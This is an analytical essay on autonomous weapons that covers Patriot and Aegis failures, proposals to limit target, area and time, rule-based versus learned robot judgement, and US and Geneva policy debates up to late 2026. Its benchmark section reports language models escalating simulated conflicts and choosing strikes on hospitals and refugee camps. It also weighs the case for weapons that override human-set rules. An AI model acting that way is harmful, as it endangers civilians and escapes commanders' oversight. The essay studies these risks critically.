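The board also explains why such mistakes were likely. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of fighting, more than 4,000 for each missile Patriot engaged. As in the example of the drone over the crowd, harmless objects far outnumbered threats. Batteries shot down two aircraft, or one for every 20,500 sorties. Although that error rate seems very low, US batteries carried out only 11 engagements, so 18% of them hit friendly aircraft. To bring that share down to 5% with nine real missiles in the sky, Patriot would have had to shoot down no more than one aircraft in about 87,000 sorties, about a quarter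 of its actual rate.

When a general asked John Hawley, an Army psychologist, to explain how his branch had got into this position, Hawley blamed decisions that others had made years before. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) writes that earlier tests had shown that the software tended to misclassify aircraft, but the developers did not fully correct the problem and crews did not learn about it in training. Designers had automated what they could and left the rest to the operators, without working out what the rest was or whether people could do it. Crews practised fixed drills until they were good at them, which did not prepare them for a friendly jet that looked like a missile on the screen.

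Hawley and the Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control. Montgomery draws nearly the opposite lesson from Patriot and Aegis, that a human in the loop cannot make up for a machine's uncertainty. These views conflict less than they seem to, because the board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic system. It objected that the Army used the same settings over Iraq, where nearly everything in the sky was friendly.

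### What the successful engagements have in common

These weapons were all built to attack objects, so their programmers did not have to write rules for telling a fighter from a civilian or recognising a surrender. Failures happened anyway, so limiting targets to objects is not enough. The successes involved objects that behave like almost nothing else. A ballistic missile falls from a great height at several times the speed of sound, and a cruise missile skimming the waves towards a warship is hard to confuse with an airliner at 12,000 feet. The failures mostly began when a jet, an airliner or a cloud of metal matched a looser description of a target.

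These weapons are also safer where there is little clutter. Phalanx, for example, is relatively safe on a ship alone at sea and much less so in a group of ships releasing chaff. Apart from the Iranian airliner, the aircraft and ships hit by mistake in these cases were on the same side as the weapon, partly because friendly aircraft have to fly close to friendly defences to land. Another reason may be that armies investigate the deaths of their own pilots thoroughly and may not record mistakes involving foreign civilians as fully.

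Using these weapons only for short periods limits software faults like the one at Dhahran and the number of innocent objects that come within range. A crew can switch a battery to automatic for the ten minutes of a raid and back again before its own aircraft return. This is hard in practice, as in the *Gettysburg* case, where friendly aircraft returned just after the Houthi missiles arrived.

The crew also needs a way to stop the weapon and enough time to use it. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute, which was enough, but their training did not encourage them to wait. A Phalanx crew has at most five seconds, so it can control the gun only by switching it off beforehand. A stop control must also work when the rest of the machine fails. Lin and colleagues cite a semi-autonomous South African army cannon that malfunctioned in October 2007, killing nine friendly soldiers and wounding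 14.

Air-defence units can already adjust these settings. Under "weapons free" they may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly, under "weapons tight" only at what they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a specific order. The American Mind's *Machines Under Command* proposes applying the same scheme to autonomous weapons. One advantage is that officers already know the vocabulary. A weapon facing fast missiles could be set to free or tight, but in the centre of Tehran the same weapon should be on hold, with a person authorising each attack. The scheme would have done little to protect the Tornado, because the software had identified the jet as hostile and the battery fired in self-defence, which even "weapons hold" permits.

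### Let machines target machines

John Canning, an engineer at the US Naval Surface Warfare Center, drew a general rule from this experience in 2006. He argued that an armed robot should be allowed to destroy missiles, radars, vehicles and guns without human approval, but that an operator should have to take over before it attacked a person. If people died because they were next to a weapon the robot destroyed, their deaths would legally count as incidental harm, as deaths do when a pilot bombs an ammunition depot.

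The obvious objection is that many machines have people inside. A T-80 tank has a crew of three, and a robot that destroys the tank will probably kill them. Enemy tank crews are lawful targets, so the legal problem is smaller than it seems. The problem is greater for anyone who thinks a person should decide each death, since nobody has considered the three people the robot kills. A crew that wants to surrender may also have no way to show it from inside a closed tank.

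The rule is even harder to apply to small weapons. A rifle is a machine, so a robot that followed the rule literally could fire at the rifle in the hands of the man who walked into the house. Canning later proposed disarming such people by destroying their weapons without killing them. That may be possible with a machine gun on a tripod, but a bullet aimed at a rifle held across a man's chest is likely to hit the man.

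Canning's rule works best when the targets are machines with nobody aboard, such as cruise missiles, artillery shells and attack drones, which are far more common now than in 2006. Even then, it depends on correct identification. The Patriot battery's software classified its target as a machine with nobody aboard, but the target was carrying two men.

### Limits on target, area and time

The ICRC recommends limits on the type of target, area, duration and number of strikes, which are more detailed than Canning's rule. It would also keep autonomous weapons away from places where civilians are present and require supervision by someone who can intervene in time. Engineers can build much of this into a weapon today, and the record of such weapons in war gives some idea of what each limit would achieve.

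| Limit | How engineers could build it in | Failure it might have prevented | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Match only weapons the enemy is known to have | The Tornado, which fitted very broad criteria | A false radar track that fits even a narrow description |
| Area | Block fire towards friendly ships and along return routes for aircraft | The hits on the *Missouri* | A damaged aircraft that strays off its route |
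| Duration | Disarm after a set time until a person restarts the system | The clock error at Dhahran | A change in the situation before time runs out |
| Number of strikes | Require fresh approval after each shot | The second missile from *Gettysburg* | A mistaken first shot, or an attack by ten missiles at once |

Area and duration multiply each other. Suppose a drone that hunts radars has a 0.1% chance of attacking the wrong thing for every 100 square kilometres it searches for an hour. Searching a square of 10 by 10 kilometres for one hour carries that risk once. If a commander sends it to search 50 by 50 kilometres for four hours, the exposure is 100 times greater, and the chance of at least one mistake rises to about 10%:

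1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

The drone and its rules are identical in both cases. The commander who chose the larger box accepted nearly all the additional risk.

Israel's Harpy is the main existing weapon of this kind. It searches beyond the sight of whoever launched it and homes in on radar emissions, without checking whether the radar is on a hospital roof. An enemy can defeat it by switching the radar off. Its successor, the Harop, adds a camera through which an operator can pick a target or break off the attack. Pakistan's military said on 8 May 2025 that it had shot down 25 Harops sent by India, while India said that it had knocked out an air-defence system at Lahore. Because operators can steer the Harop, these strikes are poor evidence of how a weapon performs without an operator.

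Any limit strict enough to matter will sometimes get in a crew's way. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that Congress set a minimum time for a human to consider each attack, because operators with less than a few seconds can end up approving attacks without really considering them. It would exempt defences against fast attacks and let commanders in the field waive the rule. The exemption is sensible for Phalanx, but it would probably also have covered the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, although they had a minute to spare. It might be better to base the exemption on the time available, so that it covered a missile five seconds away but not a suspicious track that the crew could keep watching.

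Narrow target descriptions go out of date, too. A battery that recognises only the missiles Iraq owned last year will not respond to one Iraq bought last month. Aegis crews therefore rewrite their doctrine statements as they move from one sea to another, which takes good intelligence and people who understand the rules they are changing.

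## Would a robot that judges for itself do better?

Built-in rules have worked best over open sea and at high altitude, where little happens that the programmers did not expect. Unexpected situations are common in a contested town, and jamming may prevent the robot from asking a human what to do. The strongest argument for an independently acting weapon is that the robot will still do something in such a case, even if it only holds its fire, and one that can weigh the new situation may harm fewer people than one that can't.

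Singer's checklist makes the robot fire on the T-80 whose crew is defecting with its gun turned backwards. A machine with broader judgement might consider the reversed gun, slow speed and open hatches together, and wait. It might also help in the opposite case, where soldiers are under attack near a village and a fixed 200-metre rule stops the robot from firing, even though the nearest family is sheltering behind a hill.

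Some invented figures make the argument more precise. Suppose a rule-constrained robot handles 1% of foreseen situations wrongly and 50% of unforeseen ones. An independently acting robot is less reliable in routine cases, where it errs 3% of the time, but it errs in only 20% of unforeseen ones. If f is the share of situations that nobody foresaw, the overall error rates are:

Rules: 1% × (1 − f) + 50% × f

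Judgement: 3% × (1 − f) + 20% × f

The two rates are equal when f is 6.25%. The rules do better on a quiet sea lane where f is 1% (1.5% against 3.2%), and judgement does better in a town where f is 20% (6.4% against 10.8%). The case for independence therefore depends on how often surprises occur in a given place, and on whether learned judgement copes with them better than a list of rules does.

### Rules, learning or both

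In their 2008 study for the US Navy, Lin and colleagues compared ways of giving a robot moral judgement. They call a robot "operationally moral" if its designers have foreseen every choice it will face and programmed the right response. A robot with "functional morality" assesses the moral considerations itself. They expect many robots to need functional morality, because robots will become more autonomous, meet situations their designers did not anticipate, and be too complex for engineers to predict how they will react to new inputs. The last reason is also a problem for functional morality, since a robot that judges for itself is probably even harder to predict.

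In a top-down design, engineers choose an ethical theory and turn it into an algorithm. They might use Immanuel Kant's principle that one should act only on maxims that could become universal laws, or the utilitarian aim of the greatest good for the greatest number. Lin and colleagues find that such theories are either so vague that people disagree about how to apply them, or so rigid that they go wrong in new circumstances. Kant's theory suits agents who choose their own goals, but an army wants a robot that takes its goals from a commander. A utilitarian robot might execute an innocent person to prevent a deadly riot.

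In a bottom-up design, engineers create an environment in which the robot tries things out and earns rewards for good behaviour. In one version, which imitates evolution, a programmer creates many variants of the software, scores each one in simulated battles, breeds a new generation from the best and repeats the process. Somebody still has to define the score, and "most moral" is no easier to express as a number than "excessive" is. Bottom-up systems also work best with one clear goal, while a soldier has several that conflict. Such a robot also has no rules to follow when it meets something unlike its training.

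Lin and colleagues prefer a hybrid of some fixed rules and machine learning, much as people combine inherited tendencies with upbringing. They draw on virtue ethics, which is based on judging character instead of individual acts. A virtuous military robot would be fierce towards enemies, helpful to allies and reliable in telling them apart, even in situations its programmers never imagined.

Their advice for the near future is more cautious. They thought the artificial intelligence of 2008 was too weak to carry out any of these theories, so they recommended programming in the law of war and the rules of engagement as a substitute for full morality. The robot would always obey these rules and enter only situations that its partial character could handle, which in practice makes it close to a rule-constrained weapon. Machine learning has improved enormously since then, so their doubts about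 the technology need fresh evidence, but their advice to match the robot to its surroundings does not depend on how advanced the technology is.

A hybrid's behavior depends greatly on whether the rules or the learned part makes the final decision. If the rules do, the learned part can cancel a shot that the rules permit but can't authorize one they forbid. It could save the defecting crew but not help the soldiers near the village, because the distance rule would still prevent the robot from firing. If the learned part makes the final decision, it could help in both cases, but it could also override a ban on shelling a hospital.

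### Virtuous machines and the Kunduz hospital

The philosopher Don Howard takes up the hybrid idea in his paper *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*. He accepts that nobody can write a rule for every situation, so he would add a "moral learner" to Arkin's rules. Engineers would train neural networks until the machine had acquired habits of moral response, much as parents raise a child.

Critics ask whose morality the machine should learn. Howard answers that people learn from each other's moral differences and could value the same variety in robots. He adds that moral views vary less in war because states have already agreed on the main principles of the Geneva Conventions. But those principles are general, so two armies that both accept proportionality may still disagree about whether attacking a particular bridge is proportionate, and robots trained on their examples would disagree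 too.

Howard's main example is the American attack in October 2015 on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (Doctors Without Borders) in Kunduz, Afghanistan. He argues that an autonomous drone built on Arkin's model would not have fired. Its rules would normally have included the coordinates of hospitals and other protected places, and a ban on firing at anything marked with a red cross or red crescent, which is often painted large and in high contrast on a roof. A human could have overridden the drone, but it would have warned him that he might be committing a war crime.

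This is a good argument for a fixed ban but a poor one for learned virtue. A robot relying on judgement alone might have read reports of fighters in the building and concluded that the attack was justified. Howard wants learning to supplement the rules, so his robot could avoid this, but only if the rules override what it has learned when the two conflict. The ban also works only if somebody has loaded the right coordinates or the camera can pick out the emblem in the dark.

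### Better than soldiers?

Arkin claims that a robot could behave better in battle than soldiers do, though not that it could be perfectly ethical. His main evidence about soldiers is a 2006 survey in which the US Army Surgeon General's Office questioned about 1,300 soldiers and 450 Marines serving in Iraq.

Roughly 10% admitted mistreating a non-combatant, either by damaging property unnecessarily or by hitting or kicking someone. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect, and 17% of the troops thought they should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. Well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or obtain important information. Just under 10% reported that their unit modified the rules of engagement to accomplish its mission. Asked about a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent non-combatant, 45% of soldiers and 60%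 of Marines did not agree that they would report him or her.

Very angry troops were about twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants, and those who had lost a team member also committed more violations. These findings support Arkin's case most, because a robot would not seek revenge for a teammate's death.

The survey is weaker evidence about killing. It covered kicks and broken doors, but gave no figure for how often troops shot the wrong person. Respondents were describing their own conduct, so some probably left out misconduct. Their attitudes also don't show how they acted, since a Marine who would not promise to report a comrade may never have harmed anyone. "Did not agree" can also include people who were undecided.

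The figures do not give an error rate per decision. The 10% includes both a soldier who dealt with 1,000 civilians and kicked one, and a soldier who kicked someone every week. To compare troops with robots, researchers would need to know how often each makes a wrongful decision in the same circumstances.

Soldiers also show restraint that the figures above do not measure. Arkin cites interviews with 400 American soldiers of the Second World War. Only 15% had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80% had the chance. Historians have challenged these figures. But if many soldiers do avoid killing, some civilians have survived because of it, and a robot would lack this reluctance unless someone built it in.

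Arkin gives six reasons why robots could outperform soldiers. He is describing robots that designers keep within legal limits, so his reasons may not apply to a robot without fixed rules.

| Arkin's reason | Does it hold for a robot without fixed rules? |
|---|---|
| It need not protect itself, so it can wait when unsure | Only if its training makes it wait |
| It may have better sensors | Yes |
| It has no fear or anger | It has no feelings, but it may copy the choices of people who did |
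| It need not distort facts to fit its expectations | Not necessarily, since a learned model may also ignore contrary evidence |
| It can combine more information faster | Yes, if it can handle conflicting reports |
| It can report crimes by the soldiers around it | Yes, but it needs no gun to do this |

Better sensors and faster processing would help any robot. The restraint mostly comes from Arkin's design, so anyone who removes the rules needs another source of restraint.

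### Tests of learned judgement

Much of the public evidence on learned judgement comes from tests of large language models, the software behind chatbots. These models are not weapons, and they receive written descriptions instead of camera pictures. But they can respond to situations that no programmer listed, and the argument for independent robots relies on that ability.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes two discouraging studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts, and Lamparth and colleagues found that models were much more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Developers have since replaced those models, so newer tests are more useful.

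Some newer tests measure only whether a model knows the rules. *ARMOR 2025* consists of 519 multiple-choice questions, which language models drafted from American military documents and people then checked. The best models averaged 95.4% across its categories and the worst 81.1%, while random guessing among the three options would score about 33%. One question concerns an attack expected to kill 15 civilians. The correct answer restates the rules on proportionality and precautions, so a model can choose it without being able to judge whether 15 deaths are excessive in a given case.

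Knowing a rule and following it are different abilities. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* simulated a 14-turn conflict among six countries, all played by the same model. On each turn, every country chose up to three actions from a list of 30, which included strikes on a refugee camp and a hospital. The paper ran the simulation 30 times with each of three models.

At least a sixth of each model's runs included a civilian strike, but such strikes are rarer per decision. A full run contains up to 252 choices. Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.9 civilian strikes per run, or about one in 280 choices, and LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47, or about one in 73. A real targeting system would not offer a refugee camp as an option, so the test may exaggerate the danger. But a machine fit to judge for itself should never choose the refugee camp, even when it is offered repeatedly.

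*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 tactical problems based on conflicts since 1945, with the names removed, and measured how often the models' plans complied with the law of war. Claude Opus 4.6 complied 92% of the time. Three small models that could run on a laptop complied only 31 to 38.5% of the time, and often authorised strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that these were protected.

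The case for independence begins with a drone that has lost contact. It cannot use a large model in a distant data centre and has to run its model on board, so the small models matter most here. When Li and colleagues compressed the small models further to make them faster, compliance fell to between 7.5 and 14.5%, and the models still took 17 to 20 seconds on average to answer. Better chips will ease this constraint, and a large vehicle can carry more computing power than a quadcopter, but on this evidence a small drone cannot yet judge as well as a large model.

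Li and colleagues also simulated the fog of war. On their scale from 0 to 1 for the quality of a tactical plan, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.84 with full information, 0.74 when they removed 40% of the details and 0.52 when they removed 60%. Replacing 40% of the details with conflicting ones did more damage, cutting the score to 0.48. The models generally fell back on simple measures such as troop numbers, or picked one report and ignored the others, instead of becoming more cautious or asking for clarification. The crew of the *Vincennes* made a similar mistake, which Arkin hoped robots would avoid.

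These results need independent confirmation. Li and colleagues list GPT-5.4 among the models they tested, but they date their tests to January and February 2026, before OpenAI released that model. Three of the nine models also served as judges. Using checklists written by military lawyers, those three agreed with human experts on 85 to 93% of 27 sampled cases.

### Can anyone certify learned behaviour?

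Arkin objects that a neural network can't justify its choices and that an operator can't predict them. Tests that repeat the same question support the worry about prediction. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. It varied the wording and the country that each model advised to produce 9,514 questions, and asked each one five times. On questions about escalation, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time.

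Part of this variation comes from a setting that lets chance influence each answer. If an engineer turns it down, the same question will usually produce the same answer. But a drone never meets exactly the same scene twice, and changes to the question also changed the models' answers. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use most often when advising North Korea, and three chose them more often when extra sentences described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike.

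Pressure can change behaviour too. Payne had three models play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline but won 75% of those with one, while Claude Sonnet 4 won every game without a deadline and a third of those with one. An army that tested a weapon only in unhurried exercises could badly misjudge how the weapon would behave in the last minutes of a battle. Behaviour may also drift during a long mission. The models tested in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* accepted an average of 16.5 simulated civilian deaths per strike on civilian or dual-use targets in early turns and 27.7 in late ones.

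Howard replies that people are unpredictable too, and that their explanations are often after-the-fact rationalisations. He sees no reason to demand more of robots, and points to research on making neural networks explain their choices. He suggests certifying robots by demonstrating them in realistic conditions, as engineers already do with the control systems of commercial aircraft.

Such demonstrations would need many trials. If a weapon makes no mistake in n independent trials, a tester can be 95% confident that its error rate is below roughly 3/n. To show that it wrongly attacks someone less than once in 1,000 encounters, the army would need about 3,000 flawless trials, and it might have to start again after retraining the model. Even then, the army could certify the weapon only for familiar tasks, while the argument for letting it judge for itself is about unfamiliar ones.

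Howard is right that soldiers are unpredictable too. But armies have long experience of how soldiers fail, and much less of how machines fail. Soldiers can also be punished, while there may be no one who can fairly be held responsible for a learned weapon's choices, a problem known as the responsibility gap.

### The same fault in every copy

Robots that run the same software share its mistakes, which changes how the harm is spread. Suppose 1,000 soldiers each meet a different farmer carrying a length of pipe, and each soldier has an independent 1% chance of mistaking it for a rocket launcher and firing. About ten farmers die, and it is extremely unlikely that more than 25 do. If the soldiers are instead 1,000 copies of one model, which has a 1% chance of containing a fault that makes every copy fire at the pipe, the average is still ten deaths, but there is a 99% chance that nobody dies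 and a 1% chance that all 1,000 farmers do.

Defenders can fairly reply that soldiers share faults too, as the Patriot crews did after identical training, and that engineers can repair every copy at once. If the army collects reports quickly, it may discover the fault after two deaths and switch off the other 998 robots, which would make the fleet safer than the soldiers. But this depends on a working link and on somebody noticing the mistake, so it helps least in a jammed battle, which is the situation defenders assume when they argue for independence.

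A learned model is also harder to repair than a rule. A programmer can add "a pipe is not a weapon" to a list and check the effect on the other rules. Retraining a network on pictures of pipes may change how it classifies rocket launchers, so the army has to test the whole system again. The army could instead use several different models in the same force, but models trained on similar pictures may still share the fault.

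### Killing for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser deny that anyone can reduce morality to a code, but they also raise an objection that applies even to a machine that always chooses correctly. They imagine a man who hates an ethnic group and longs to kill its members. When his country fights a just war against an army from that group, he enlists, obeys every rule and kills only lawful targets. Something still seems wrong with his conduct. They also imagine a soldier who obeys the rules equally well but feels nothing about the harm he causes.

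In their view, an army that could choose would rather send someone who fights for good reasons, such as protecting innocent people. A machine has no such reasons, so sending one is like sending the unfeeling soldier. The argument does not depend on how often machines make mistakes, and better technology would weaken it only if machines could one day act for moral reasons.

One reply is that a missile has no reasons either, and nobody objects to it on that ground. The reasons belong to the person who launches it. Purves and his colleagues can answer that an autonomous weapon, unlike a missile aimed at a chosen target, selects whom to kill after it is launched, so the commander's reasons may not extend to that particular death. This answer is strongest against a weapon that acts independently. When a rule-constrained robot fires at a T-80, it acts on a permission that someone wrote for a reason,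 even if that person never considered the individual tank.

Another reply is that the choice is between a machine without reasons and real soldiers, whose reasons are sometimes bad. The 2006 survey suggests that many troops serving in Iraq had little respect for civilians. If Howard is right about rationalisation, it may also be impossible to know why a soldier fired.

Purves and his colleagues accept that far fewer mistakes could outweigh their objection. The objection can therefore settle the choice between a robot and a soldier who would harm about the same number of civilians, but it is hard to see how it could justify sending the soldier if he would kill many more than the robot.

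## What do armies and states now require?

American policy allows all three designs but makes some harder to approve than others. The United States does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Defense Primer* (2026), although news reports have often claimed that it does. The policy also leaves its most important terms undefined, and diplomats in Geneva have difficulty defining theirs too.

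### Directive 3000.09

The U.S. Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

A human-commanded weapon goes through the normal process for buying weapons. An autonomous weapon usually needs approval from three senior officials before formal development starts, and again before troops receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the head of research for the first and the head of acquisition for the second.

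The main exemption from this review is for autonomous weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships with people aboard against very fast or very large attacks, provided that an operator supervises the weapon and it fires only at equipment. Phalanx fits this description. The robot that watched an armed man enter a house would need the senior officials' approval if it picked its own human targets. The directive partly matches John Canning's rule that machines should target machines, because it makes weapons that attack people harder to approve, but it doesn't require an operator to take over those attacks.

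The officials must check that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get an operator's input before continuing. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour and try the weapon against an enemy who adapts to it. The people responsible for the weapon must also be able to audit and explain its technology and data.

A rule-constrained weapon has an advantage here because an auditor can read its rules. An independently acting weapon could still pass, but its makers would find it harder to explain and would have to test it again if learning changed how it operates. It must also go back to the senior officials after a substantial change to its algorithms, targets or surroundings. In practice, this favours a model that stops learning before launch.

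The directive lists "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes of failure, alongside jamming, coding errors and human mistakes. Designers must reduce the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, so they cannot comply by building a weapon that never attacks. The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level, so the officials who approve the weapon must decide what is acceptable.

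"Appropriate" is just as open. A 2018 American government paper called it a flexible term whose meaning can vary with the weapon, the type of warfare and even the function within a weapon. The Congressional Research Service adds that human judgement means broad involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. A commander who sends a drone to hunt radars for four hours might meet this standard by studying the area before launch. The directive does not specify how recent the commander's information must be or how many drones one person may launch.

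The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review for urgent military need. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when this happens, which at least makes it harder for waivers to become routine without outsiders noticing.

Bondar and Mande, writing for CSIS, argue that officials still apply the definition of an autonomous weapon to the drone or missile, even though the software that commands it may choose the targets. Suppose a program picks 40 lorries from video feeds and assigns a drone to each. Each drone looks semi-autonomous because it attacks only its assigned lorry, but no operator has selected any of the lorries. The directive's wording already covers this case if officials treat the program and the drones as one weapon. Bondar and Mande want the revised directive to include the software explicitly.

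A policy also needs people to apply it. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of ten officials working on ten Pentagon AI projects, some of which identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four officials said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The office that helps teach these principles had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to describe the whole department, and some were at an early stage, but reviews by senior officials depend on the work done within projects like these.

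### A presidential order and a missed deadline

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the memorandum that ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". It defines that chain as the succession of individuals through which authority passes "to accomplish a lawful objective".

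A human-commanded robot meets the memorandum's standard almost by definition. A rule-constrained one does too, if officers with the right authority approve its rules. An independently acting weapon may also qualify, because the memorandum calls for systems that people can steer and monitor but does not require a person to choose each target. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, which fits a trained model at least as well as a list of rules.

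The memorandum does not settle whether a robot may refuse an order. Grimal and Pollard propose a machine that checks its commander's orders against the law, which seems to put the machine above the chain of command. But the definition covers only lawful objectives, so a lawyer could argue that a robot respects the chain of command when it refuses to shoot prisoners. The updated directive would be the natural place to settle the question.

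The 90 days ended on 3 September. No revised directive had appeared in public by 4 December 2026, so the 2023 version is the latest known text. The Pentagon could have issued a revision without publishing it, although the law requires it to notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days.

Meanwhile the Pentagon is building an organisation to use these weapons. Vincent reports that an internal memo of 30 November set 7 January 2027 as the deadline for sending the president a nominee to lead the Autonomous Warfare Command. The memo also directed officials to discuss the command's legal powers with Congress by the end of December. If Congress does not pass legislation, the defence secretary can delegate powers he already has. Vincent lists no deadline for the directive.

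American targeting doctrine from April 2026 foresees AI starting actions while people monitor it, with the human on the loop. If the software sends a camera drone to look at a road, little changes, because a person can still decide whether to attack. But if it launches an attack on a target it has chosen, the weapon is autonomous under Directive 3000.09 and will usually need the senior review. Monitoring alone doesn't exempt it, because the exemption for supervised lethal weapons covers only defence against equipment.

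### What the Senate committee wants to put into law

A directive is an internal policy, so a defence secretary can change it much more easily than Congress can change a law. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would write parts of the directive into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI while stressing human judgement and responsibility. The committee's Republican majority accepted text that largely follows a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons.

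Under the draft, a weapon must let human operators supervise it, intervene and take manual control, and give them enough data to do so. It must record the data and logic it used to select targets. The Pentagon would have to keep reports on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft's only absolute prohibition is on using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

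All three designs could meet the other conditions, but not equally well. Arkin's governor would keep the required records almost automatically, while a neural network's records would probably show little of its logic. The records of near misses would probably be the most useful, since armies otherwise tend to learn about a fault only after somebody dies.

The requirement to supervise and intervene is hard to apply to a drone that has lost its link to its operator. On a strict reading, the bill would ban attacks then unless the operator had already chosen the target, but on a loose reading, a timer that disarms the warhead would count as a way to intervene. The difference matters a great deal to commanders because jamming is one of the main reasons they want autonomous weapons.

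The draft also repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* criticises the failure to spell out what such judgement would look like. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who is behind some of the draft's provisions, said in a statement that "lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm". The general requirements don't go that far, since they would allow a person to supervise a weapon that makes lethal decisions by algorithm.

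The bill would give the Pentagon's operational testing office the job of making sure these weapons work as expected against a realistic enemy, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The bill was still a committee draft in June, and both houses of Congress have to pass it before the president can sign it.

### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

The American AI company Anthropic had a contract with the Pentagon that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed the two limits, according to the Arms Control Association.

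Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly because of their unreliability. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said in February that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defence.

The government argues that elected leaders and military commanders should decide how the armed forces fight. The White House memorandum, issued after the dispute, requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system that troops depend on. A supplier that withdrew its software during a battle could get soldiers killed. The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, but allows waivers of up to a year.

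The word "lawful" makes the two sides' positions look easier to reconcile than they are. No American law or policy bans autonomous weapons as such, so a promise to use a model only lawfully would allow the Pentagon to put it in any of the three designs, as long as each weapon passed its reviews and its users obeyed the law of war. Anthropic's clause would have excluded its models from weapons that choose and attack targets without a human in the loop, whether or not those weapons followed fixed rules. Under either position, the Pentagon could still have used another supplier's model.

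A contract is a weak way to regulate weapons, because it binds only one company's product and the next contract may leave out the restriction. It also lets a private firm decide a question of public policy. But the supplier often knows better than the buyer how its model fails, and a company that believes its product will kill the wrong people has a good reason not to sell it for use in weapons. It would be better to require the supplier to disclose its test results to the officials who approve the weapon. They could then refuse approval, and their refusal would apply to every supplier.

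The Pentagon's response was much harsher than a change of supplier. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then ordered the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and bar defence contractors from working with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). By about 1 October a US appeals court had upheld the blacklisting, according to a headline beside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

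That ruling concerns how the government may treat a supplier, so it does not settle how much human judgement a weapon needs. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, asks in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress should have the authority to set the limit. He would give that authority to Congress, which can turn a policy into a legal guarantee.

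### Two more years in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. The talks became formal in 2017, when they moved to a group of governmental experts. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

In November 2026 a review conference of the convention gave the experts two more years to draft an instrument, without settling whether it will be legally binding. A binding protocol would oblige the states that joined it to change their weapons or their orders, while governments could abandon a political declaration without breaking the law. The United States has promoted a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, which 58 states had endorsed by November 2024.

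The result fell short of the binding treaty that the UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross called on states in 2023 to conclude by 2026. About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations want a complete ban on lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. Many other states would accept a treaty that bans some of these weapons and regulates the rest. In September 2025, 42 states said in a joint statement that the group's draft text was a good enough basis for negotiations.

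The United States has long opposed a ban, arguing that automation can make attacks more accurate and so reduce civilian casualties. This argument is convincing for a drone that steers into a tank instead of missing it and hitting a house. It is less convincing for a weapon that searches a town for people, because accurate steering does not help if the weapon has selected the wrong person.

Russia considers the existing law of war sufficient for autonomous weapons and new binding rules unnecessary. In December 2024, Russia, Belarus and North Korea were the only states to vote against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, while 166 voted in favour. The existing law applies to every autonomous weapon, but lawyers disagree about whether it requires a person to verify each target. A new treaty could settle that.

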